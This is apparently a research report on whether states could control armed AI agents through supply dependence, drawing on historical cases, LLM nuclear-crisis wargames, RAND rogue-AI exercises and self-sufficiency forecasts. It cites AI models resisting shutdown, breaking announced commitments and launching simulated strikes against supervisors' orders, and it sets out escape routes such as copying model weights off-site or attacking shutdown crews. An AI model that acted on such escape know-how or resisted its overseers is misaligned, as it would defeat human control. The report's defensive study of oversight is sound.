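Wagner was a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. It is the closest human parallel to an armed agent that depends on its own state for supplies. According to Janes (2023), President Putin said after Wagner's mutiny that the state had fully funded the group from May 2022 to May 2023.

In February 2023 Prigozhin accused the defence ministry of withholding ammunition from Wagner, which the ministry denied. London Politica's *Behind the conflict* reports that Wagner blamed the shortage for hundreds of deaths a day. In early May Prigozhin announced that Wagner would leave Bakhmut, the Ukrainian city it had spent months attacking. Within days he said the ministry had promised him more shells, and Wagner stayed and took the city. The shortage had weakened Wagner without making it obedient. Because the Kremlin wanted Bakhmut,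 Wagner could also threaten to withhold its own services.

The ministry then tried to take formal control. On 10 June Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with the ministry before 1 July, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023). Prigozhin refused, and refused again after Putin backed the order. Dawn's *Russia moves to take direct control of private military group* (2023) quotes him predicting that the ministry would stop Wagner's weapons and ammunition, and that officials would "come running" with both once they were in trouble. A Wagner commander known as Pioner, quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Voluntary (but compulsory) contracts* (2023), thought the whole purpose of the order was to cut Wagner's supplies. On 16 June Prigozhin delivered a rival contract to the ministry. British intelligence thought this was probably another attempt to undermine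 the ministry's authority, according to Euromaidan Press' *Prigozhin escalates conflict with Russia’s Ministry of Defense* (2023).

A week later Prigozhin's men crossed from Ukraine into Russia. *Prigozhin's Mutiny by the Hour* (Pir-Budagyan, 2023) describes how they took the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don and how some came within about 120 km of Moscow. On 24 June Prigozhin made a deal with the Kremlin and called off the march.

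No good public figure exists for how much ammunition Wagner had during its mutiny. It had enough to reach Rostov and drive most of the way to Moscow, which took less than fighting a war would. A state that measures an agent's stocks against its assigned mission could similarly misjudge the risk, because the agent may need far less to seize a depot or a headquarters.

### What provoked the mutiny

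Andrei Kartapolov, who chaired the defence committee in Russia's lower house of parliament, blamed the mutiny on the contracts. According to Cyprus Mail (2023), he said that everyone had begun to carry out Shoigu's order except Prigozhin, who then learned that Wagner would no longer fight in Ukraine. Kartapolov had a reason to prefer this explanation, because a quarrel over contracts embarrasses the army less than a revolt over dead soldiers. But Prigozhin and Pioner had both connected the order with Wagner's supplies before the mutiny, so they were not doing so to explain it.

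Prigozhin gave a different reason for marching, saying he wanted to stop military leaders who had destroyed the lives of tens of thousands of Russian soldiers. Social Europe takes this as a reference to the ammunition shortage. He also claimed that the army had just attacked a Wagner camp, which the ministry denied. Pir-Budagyan says Wagner and the ministry had been at odds for years.

The signing deadline explains why Prigozhin marched in late June rather than in February or May, when he was complaining loudest about ammunition. The old grievances explain only why he hated the ministry. However, Wagner had also just handed over Bakhmut and left the front, so its men were free to march for the first time in months. The deadline and the withdrawal came too close together to fully separate their effects by timing. The deadline probably turned an old feud into a revolt by giving Prigozhin a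 reason to act before he lost control of his army, but a commander without the feud might have signed.

Three weeks' notice was also a bad length, because it gave Prigozhin time to organise but was too short for the ministry to run down Wagner's stocks first.

The mutiny ended because the Kremlin offered Prigozhin a deal. Janes reports that the security service was to drop the criminal charges and that he had to leave for Belarus. Exactly two months after the mutiny began, he died in a plane crash. The Kremlin denied killing him, but many people suspected it had. An AI agent that had learned from accounts of the episode might distrust a similar offer.

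### Iran's F-14s

The Shah of Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the United States in 1974, together with spare parts and 284 long-range Phoenix missiles, for $2 billion. Trench Art reports that 79 of the aircraft had arrived by the time the 1979 revolution drove him out and Washington imposed an arms embargo. Iran immediately lost access to parts and to the manufacturer's help, but it still had its stock and people who knew the aircraft. Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats* counts 120 trained pilots and radar officers in 1979 and another 100 people in training.

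| Period | Estimate | Share of the original 79 |
|---|---|---|
| War with Iraq, 1980–88 | 15 to 20 operational at a time, sometimes fewer than 10 | 19–25%, at times under 13% |
| February 1985 | 25 in one flypast over Tehran | 32% |
| Early 2024 | Up to 10 left, an unknown number of them airworthy | 13% at most |
| Early 2026 | 20 to 25 left, fewer than 12 fully operational | Under 15% |

The wartime range is an American estimate, and Iran claimed far more. The flypast shows that the American estimate was too low for at least one day, though an air force can spend months preparing its aircraft for a parade. The last two rows, from Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why* and Asianet Newsable, disagree about how many aircraft were left. Iran's own records would not settle much, because officials repeatedly altered combat reports for political, religious or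 personal reasons, according to Air & Space Magazine.

Despite these doubts, it is fairly clear that Iran lost the use of most of the fleet within a few years but kept a small part of it operating for decades. The embargo was only one cause of the early loss, because the revolution also drove out or purged many of the people who had run the Shah's air force.

Cannibalisation, or stripping some aircraft to repair others, accounts for much of the long survival. Suppose each of the forty boats in the strait has ten essential parts, and each part has a 5 percent chance of failing for good in any year. If nobody swaps parts, a boat gets through the year with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, so about 24 of the forty still run. If mechanics can move any working part to any boat, the only limit is the type of part that has failed most often, and about 36 boats run. After ten years, probably none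 of the boats would work without swapping, while about 19 would with it. An agent that planned all of these swaps perfectly would still need mechanics to carry them out.

Iran also found parts abroad and learned to make some at home. Asianet Newsable describes engineers copying components and rebuilding basic avionics. Michigan Public (2026) reports a long-running smuggling ring. According to Jalopnik, arms dealers could for a time buy surplus F-14 parts directly from the US government, which was enforcing the embargo, and sell them on to Iran. After the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the United States shredded many of them to stop this.

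None of this gave Iran a healthy air force. StrategyPage's *The Iranian Air Force Abides* (2015) judged it "largely a fraud", with many aircraft unable to fly for lack of parts. But bombing finally threatened to end the F-14's service. Israeli video shows two being destroyed in June 2025, and Michigan Public reports that strikes in March 2026 may have hit the last ones able to fly.

The embargo did not make Iran friendlier to Washington. Selling parts may have influenced Iran more than withholding them. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran weapons and parts, including some for F-14s, to try to free American hostages in Lebanon. Three hostages came home, but kidnappers took three more. Iran had learned that it could get parts in exchange for hostages. Similarly, a state that restores an AI agent's supplies after every act of defiance would teach the agent that defiance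 gets supplies restored.

### Skydio's batteries

China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024. OODA Loop reports that the foreign ministry cited American military aid to Taiwan as the reason. Skydio made its drones in the United States and had moved most of its parts supply out of China, but all its batteries still came from one factory in Dongguan owned by the Japanese company TDK. DigiTimes reports that China ordered the factory to stop supplying Skydio before Skydio had found another source.

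Skydio told customers that it had a substantial stock but did not expect new suppliers until the following spring, roughly six months away. Until then it would ship one battery with each drone. It offered customers longer software terms to make up for the inconvenience, according to DroneLife (2024).

Rationing batteries let Skydio keep delivering drones, but each drone could fly less. If a flight takes half an hour and a recharge takes an hour and a half, a drone with one battery is in the air a quarter of the time, while a drone with four can fly almost continuously. The shortage would hardly affect a police force that flies twice a day, but it would limit a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit. Ukraine had already received more than 1,000 Skydio drones, and Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war* reports that Ukraine had asked for thousands of the newest model.

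Skydio asked officials in Taiwan and Washington for help and said it would go on supporting Taiwan. If China hoped to change the company's behaviour, Skydio's public statements show no sign that it succeeded. SpaceWar's *US drone maker says China sanctions to hit supply chain* quotes Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, as saying that China wanted to destroy a competitor. If he was right, the sanctions were an attempt at denial, and Skydio's political choices hardly mattered. Either way, the sanctions showed every other drone maker that batteries were a weak point and gave them a reason to look for suppliers outside China.

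### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had used special versions of Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with the mass surveillance AI made possible. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto.

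On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the two penalties he threatened. He might label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on those terms. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was a necessity.

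Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The Pentagon was free to change suppliers, but the order and the label also threatened Anthropic's other business, and Anthropic still kept both limits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, compared with at most $200 million for Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement.

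The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model approved for classified settings, and that American forces were still using it in the war with Iran after the ban. Before the break, an official had admitted that Claude's rivals were "just behind" on specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

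Replacing the model itself was quick. Scientific American explains that most of the delay came from changing everything people had built around it. Pentagon staff had 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Maven targeting system had switched months earlier, but on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, said the work was only about 90 percent complete. Civilian agencies that relied on Claude less moved much faster. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

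Accounts differ on how much losing Claude disrupted work. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven, said in an October interview that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models, so Sankar had a commercial reason to say this. An official quoted by Fine Day Radio said that staff had gone back to Excel for large data queries that Claude used to handle. Both may be right, since a targeting team may have had a ready replacement while another office did not.

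The Pentagon kept Claude until it had substitutes, so this case does not test a sudden cut-off. By Steckler's figures, Claude had made Maven's users five times as productive, so switching it off in March without a replacement might have reduced the number of targets they could process by 80 percent in the middle of a war. A state that suspected its planning model of pursuing the model's own aims would have to choose between keeping it and losing such capacity, without six months to prepare. A hostile agent could also make removal harder, whereas Claude did nothing to resist and Anthropic had offered to help.

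### The lawsuits and the talks

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had imposed it under two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had no good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law, upholding the label by two votes to one on 25 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, and noted that the model's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular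 overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties filed a brief supporting the request and warning that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

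The two sides never entirely stopped talking. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to agreeing contract terms. In April Amodei discussed Anthropic's cybersecurity model Mythos with White House officials, and press reports cited by the California court said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. But in early September Michael said the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

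### Weaker long before helpless

| | Wagner | Iran's F-14s | Skydio | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input withheld | Shells, allegedly, with a wider cut-off feared | Parts and the maker's support | Batteries | Permission for two uses, then all use of Claude |
| Who held it | Russia's defence ministry | The US government | China, through a Japanese-owned factory | Anthropic for new models, the Pentagon for installed ones |
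| How long the target lasted | Long enough to mutiny | Up to 47 years, with far fewer aircraft | Months, on stock and rationing | Over six months, because the Pentagon kept Claude while it switched |
| Substitutes | Little sign of any | Stripped aircraft, smuggled and home-made parts | New suppliers | Models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia |
| Change in choices | Towards revolt | Briefly, if at all, when parts were for sale | None visible | Neither side gave way |

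Wagner, Iran and Skydio all lost capacity well before they lost the ability to act. The same pattern seems likely wherever a force has stocks and can choose how to use them, because it sends what it has left to the most important work. The Pentagon fits this pattern less well because it never went without a model. The pattern fails when a machine needs a continuous supply of something it cannot store, as with the drones that depended on Starlink.

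A partial loss can be useful if the state wants an agent to do less, but it may not be enough if a small remaining force can still do the damage. A single working F-14 provides little air power, whereas one armed boat might frighten merchant ships out of a strait.

### Who holds the lever

An American company's drones depended on a Chinese order to a Japanese-owned factory. Iran's fighter jets depended on Washington for parts, but dealers, smugglers and at one point the White House itself supplied them. In Ukraine, SpaceX and Chinese makers of optical fibre made the decisions that mattered. Wagner was the only case in which the state clearly controlled its own force's supplies, but in May the ministry still needed that force too much to use its control freely.

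In the Anthropic case, the California court found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was in a Pentagon system, although Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The model did not update itself, and Anthropic could not see what users typed. Its two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

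Installed software therefore keeps working after the developer stops supplying new versions, like shells already in a depot and unlike a satellite service, which the provider can switch off. Withholding new versions puts the user at a greater disadvantage as rivals improve. Training can restrain use even after delivery, because a model trained to refuse some tasks continues to refuse them wherever it runs. This lets the developer influence what the model does, but the developer cannot use it to stop the model later.

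This is partly good news for a state that worries about its own agent, because the Pentagon needed nobody's permission to remove Claude. But if an agent took control of the servers it ran on, the company that made it might have no way to switch it off, and the state would again have to cut the power. Giving the company a remote switch would solve this, but it would also create the dependence that Michael complained about in his memo.

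### Threats that leave no record

The cases in the table are not a random sample, and they may understate how often supply threats work, because a threat that succeeds quickly may never reach a newspaper or a court. If 60 of every 100 threats succeeded quietly and 40 failed, and outsiders learned of 5 percent of the successes and half of the failures, the public record would contain 3 successes and 20 failures. The apparent success rate would be about 13 percent instead of the true 60 percent.

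Two of the cases show signs of the missing successes. Shoigu sent his order to every volunteer unit, and Kartapolov said the rest had started to comply. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. Some of those units and companies may have given in to pressure, while others may have been happy to sign anyway. Telling them apart would take interviews or internal records, which both governments have reasons to keep private.

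## Simulations: AI models under threat and officials attempting a shutdown

Threats that work quietly rarely become public, but researchers can log every threat and response in a simulation. In some simulations, AI models lead imaginary countries through a crisis. In others, officials try to stop an AI that has already escaped control.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more warheads and the other had a larger army, much like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

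Both leaders moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose its actual move. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Occasionally, a random accident made a nuclear move one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

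| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14, both by accident | 1 of 14, by choice |

The first two rows leave out the games in which a model played itself. The last two include them and count both sides.

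At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike on Payne's scale in 20 of the 21 games. Payne counts this as tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, which may be too high. His scale puts a threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) above a limited battlefield strike (450), so a side that went straight to the threat would pass 450 without firing anything.

### Threats, deadlines and losses

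Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves for which Payne could see the opponent's next move, and after 18 percent of those at the tactical level or above. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. But these figures are hard to interpret without the de-escalation rate after ordinary moves. Nuclear moves helped if that rate was 10 percent, for example, but backfired if it was 40 percent.

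The few threats that worked came from sides that had already shown they would follow through. This gives a navy a reason to withhold one day's fuel instead of just announcing that it could withhold all fuel.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most under a deadline. Its most aggressive move in a typical game scored 175, the level of nuclear posturing, without a deadline and 900 with one. In a game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had expected a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it did.

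Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story, which in some cases included the fear of a first strike or the fall of a government. Even so, this result may matter most for supply threats, because cutting off fuel creates a deadline. If an agent's boats have four days of fuel, it has four days to achieve its goal, and it may take its biggest risk on the last day even after behaving well for months. A navy could soften the deadline by continuing small deliveries while it negotiates, but the boats could then patrol for longer.

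When losing, the models sometimes fought less hard, but they never chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Their mildest move was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

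A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game gave territory to the more aggressive side, so a model that conceded would usually lose ground. A state that threatens its agent's supplies can offer continued service in return for obedience, so the agent has a reason to concede, unlike the models in Payne's game.

His results are more worrying for a state that relies on an agent's promises. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. It went further than announced in 70 percent of cases at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record but still failed to adjust. A navy could make the same mistake if it trusts an agent to bring its boats home because the agent has kept smaller promises.

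Models in the games about rising and declining powers also reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted against them, as the theory of the commitment problem predicts. But the model playing the rising power had been told that its opportunity might not come again, so some of this reasoning just repeated the instructions.

### Other games, other results

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected the same aggression but did not see it at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and set their own aims. They held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The crisis ended in nuclear use only when Red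 had an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they do not know which difference mattered. But the third version is the most relevant to the agent in the strait, because a military agent has an assigned objective.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used single questions instead of a game. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and the wording. They put every version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, while the share of nuclear threats ranged from 8 to 22 percent.

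GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It almost never chose nuclear use when answering Jensen and colleagues' questions, but it reached the level of a tactical strike in 9 of its 14 appearances in Payne's game. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to escalate during a game but only one when answering a question. Still, a navy that tested its agent with a questionnaire could badly misjudge how the agent would behave in a long confrontation.

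When Jensen and colleagues added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, nuclear answers rose modestly, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The country being advised mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) finds that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

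The models' answers to the same prompt also varied. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a military agent were this inconsistent, a threat to cut off its supplies might work once and fail the next time under identical conditions.

One small check suggests that models may bargain if they can set terms. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option on a few arms-control questions, and the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they offered to cooperate under certain conditions.

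These studies simulate conflicts between countries and provide little evidence about whether models obey orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a more relevant 2025 study, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns against treating any such game as proof that a model is safe. One danger is that a language model may both choose a player's move and decide its outcome, so the model's own assumptions determine what happens in the game. Matlin would use open-ended wargames to find an agent's failures, but would require separate, auditable evidence before a game influences military plans. By that standard, the navy would need evidence from outside the game before trusting an agent that backed down in a simulated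 fuel dispute.

### How to test a supply threat

In published shutdown tests, most models have usually let people switch them off, but some have resisted in a substantial share of runs. The same model can resist in almost no runs or in most of them, depending on its instructions.

How a model responds to being switched off does not show how it would respond to a conditional threat. Payne, League and Dawson, and Jensen and colleagues did not test such a threat either, because none of them made a model depend on its own government for supplies and then threatened to withhold them.

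A fairly simple experiment could do so. A model would run a simulated patrol with a goal that a recall would defeat, and it would need fuel every few days. In every run, the navy would order the boats home. The researchers would change only what came with the order:

- **Credible threat:** the navy says it will stop the fuel, and the model's records show that the navy controls the only depot.
- **Empty threat:** the navy says the same thing, but the records show a second depot that will keep supplying the boats.
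- **No threat:** the navy gives only the order.

The model has to be able to discover that the empty threat is empty. Otherwise it would look exactly like the credible one, and the researchers would learn nothing from comparing them. Here are some invented results for 100 runs of each kind:

| Obeys a credible threat | Obeys an empty threat | Obeys with no threat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
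| 80 | 55 | 50 | Dependence on the fuel restrains the model |
| 80 | 78 | 50 | The model responds to threatening language, whatever the facts |
| 80 | 79 | 81 | The model obeys orders anyway |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | The threat provokes defiance |

In the first row, the gap of 25 runs between the credible and empty threats is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 5 between the empty threat and no threat could easily be due to chance. With only 21 runs in total, as in Payne's tournament, even the larger gap would be hard to distinguish from chance.

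The researchers could then repeat the credible threat with different amounts of fuel already in the tanks. If the restraint condition is right, obedience should fall as the stocks grow. The researchers would also need to vary the wording and the country, since both can affect a model's answers.

A model trained to follow orders might obey in nearly every run, as in the third row. That would be good news about the model, but the researchers would need to give it a stronger conflicting goal to find out whether the fuel mattered.

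### Officials face a rogue AI

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how people might handle a shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 government participants were in the fourth group.

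Each group had two hours to act as the president's top national security advisers. At the start, they learned of a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when the government had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

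The groups struggled most to work out who had attacked. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require even closer cooperation with China, to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The government could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would be damaging. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

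A navy whose boats ignore a recall would have a smaller version of this problem. The AI agent controlling them might be pursuing its own aim, an enemy might have hijacked it, or jamming might have blocked the order. Threatening to cut off fuel makes sense only in the first case, because an enemy would welcome the boats running out of fuel and a jammed agent would not receive the threat. Actually cutting off fuel would limit the damage from a disobedient or hijacked agent, but it might strand jammed boats that would have returned once the order got through. Cutting off fuel therefore depends less on knowing the cause than threatening to do so.

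All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, or how to turn off some without turning off everything. The government would need help from the companies that made and ran the machines, including foreign ones. Some participants wanted physical off-switches, because a software switch might not work on a machine the AI had already taken over. Two groups discussed how putting switches in so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

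In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the AI, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to understand its aims so that they could communicate with it. Because the AI in the scenario stayed silent, they could not offer it terms or learn whether it had understood a threat.

Smith and colleagues recorded what participants wanted but did not test whether a shutdown would have worked. The scenario also steered the discussion toward a shutdown, since its government was already considering shutting down digital systems. The gaps participants identified are more informative. The group, which included former senior officials, indicated that the United States had neither a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out.

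### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examined what a government could do if an AI had already spread worldwide. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can keep running without human maintainers. A threat to cut off supplies works only if the AI depends on people to keep it running, and the last assumption removes most of that dependence. Vermeer considers only measures that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help, and leaves out attempts to deter or coerce the AI.

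| Option | Expected effect | Collateral damage | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Damages electronics and power grids over a wide area | Loss of people's own power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation | How much of the AI's hardware would survive |
| Internet shutdown | Slows the AI's spread and hinders coordination between copies, without deleting them | Disruption to finance, industry, public safety and armed forces | Whether the AI could find other routes |
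| Specialised AI | Takes computing power from the rogue AI or deletes its copies | Probably less physical damage, but the tool could escape control too | Whether a tool that people can control could win |

A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength, and many data centres may have similar protection.

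The strongest pulse also covers a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75 percent of the peak field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first explosion for an attack and retaliate. The pulse could also damage the power grid more than the AI's processors. Sites with backup power might then keep running while the people trying to stop the AI lost their electricity.

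**Internet shutdown.** Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the biggest network companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States could not easily arrange this alone, because many of those companies are abroad.

It would have a better chance with the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine are based in the United States. Even if all 12 stopped, stored copies of the records would keep many websites reachable for about a day, and an AI could bypass the system by using numerical addresses.

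Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to evade but much harder to carry out. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic, which might be enough for an AI to send short orders to its copies.

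Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But a program independent enough to win might also escape control. An off-switch would help people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first.

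Vermeer considers specialised AI the most likely of the three to work, though also highly speculative, and thinks none of them is reliable. He has more confidence in prevention and in plans that governments agree on before a crisis. He adds that if authorities can identify specific targets, measures such as cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

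### One agent on known hardware

A navy that wants to stop its own agent should be able to identify the servers the agent runs on, because it bought them and knows which building they are in. It can send someone to switch them off without shutting down the internet or detonating anything in space.

The more copies an agent has, the less likely the state is to stop them all. If the state has a 99 percent chance of finding and stopping any one copy, its chance of stopping all of them is only 37 percent for 100 copies (0.99¹⁰⁰) and below 1 percent for 500. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The odds would be different if one mistake, such as an error in the list of servers, could hide many copies.

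The list of servers therefore has to be right, and the agent must not be able to edit it. The navy also needs a way to give orders that does not pass through the agent's network, as one of RAND's groups realised when it asked for secure communications. Somebody also has to be willing to turn the agent off, which is a harder decision if the state relies on it for air defence.

Unlike an ordinary program, a military agent has weapons, which it could use against the people sent to its data centre to shut it down. The navy can reduce this risk by keeping the data centre out of the drones' range or by guarding it with forces the agent does not command.

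A shutdown is easy only while the agent stays where it is. If its model were a 500-gigabyte file, the agent could send a copy elsewhere in about 67 minutes over a data-centre connection of one gigabit per second. Over a satellite link that uploads at 10 megabits per second, it would need more than four and a half days. The copy would also need a suitable server, which a contractor or another military unit might have. A strict limit on outgoing data could therefore give the navy days to act instead of an hour. In RAND's scenario, the government took a week to confirm who was behind the attack, long enough to send the file over either connection.

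## Forecasts: when AI could do without human labour

Vermeer assumed a rogue AI that could keep running without human maintainers. No AI can do that today, and forecasters differ by decades on when one might. A military agent could escape its state's leverage much sooner, because it needs far less than a whole economy.

### A population that needs nobody

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, proposed a test of AI self-sufficiency in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, power stations, factories and robots as well as the software.

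The AI would first need a steady supply of power, because its chips can't run without it. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that hold the chips, and other robots would have to repair those robots. The AI could at first grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies ran on its existing chips. Once those gains ran out, it would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto them with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also have to build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, the AI would need substitutes for exhausted materials and protection from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

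An AI could be capable of all this and still fail the test. If people were still running the power stations when they died, the AI might not build enough robots in time to take over their work. Cotra expects no more than a couple of years to pass between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work.

### Ten years or fifty

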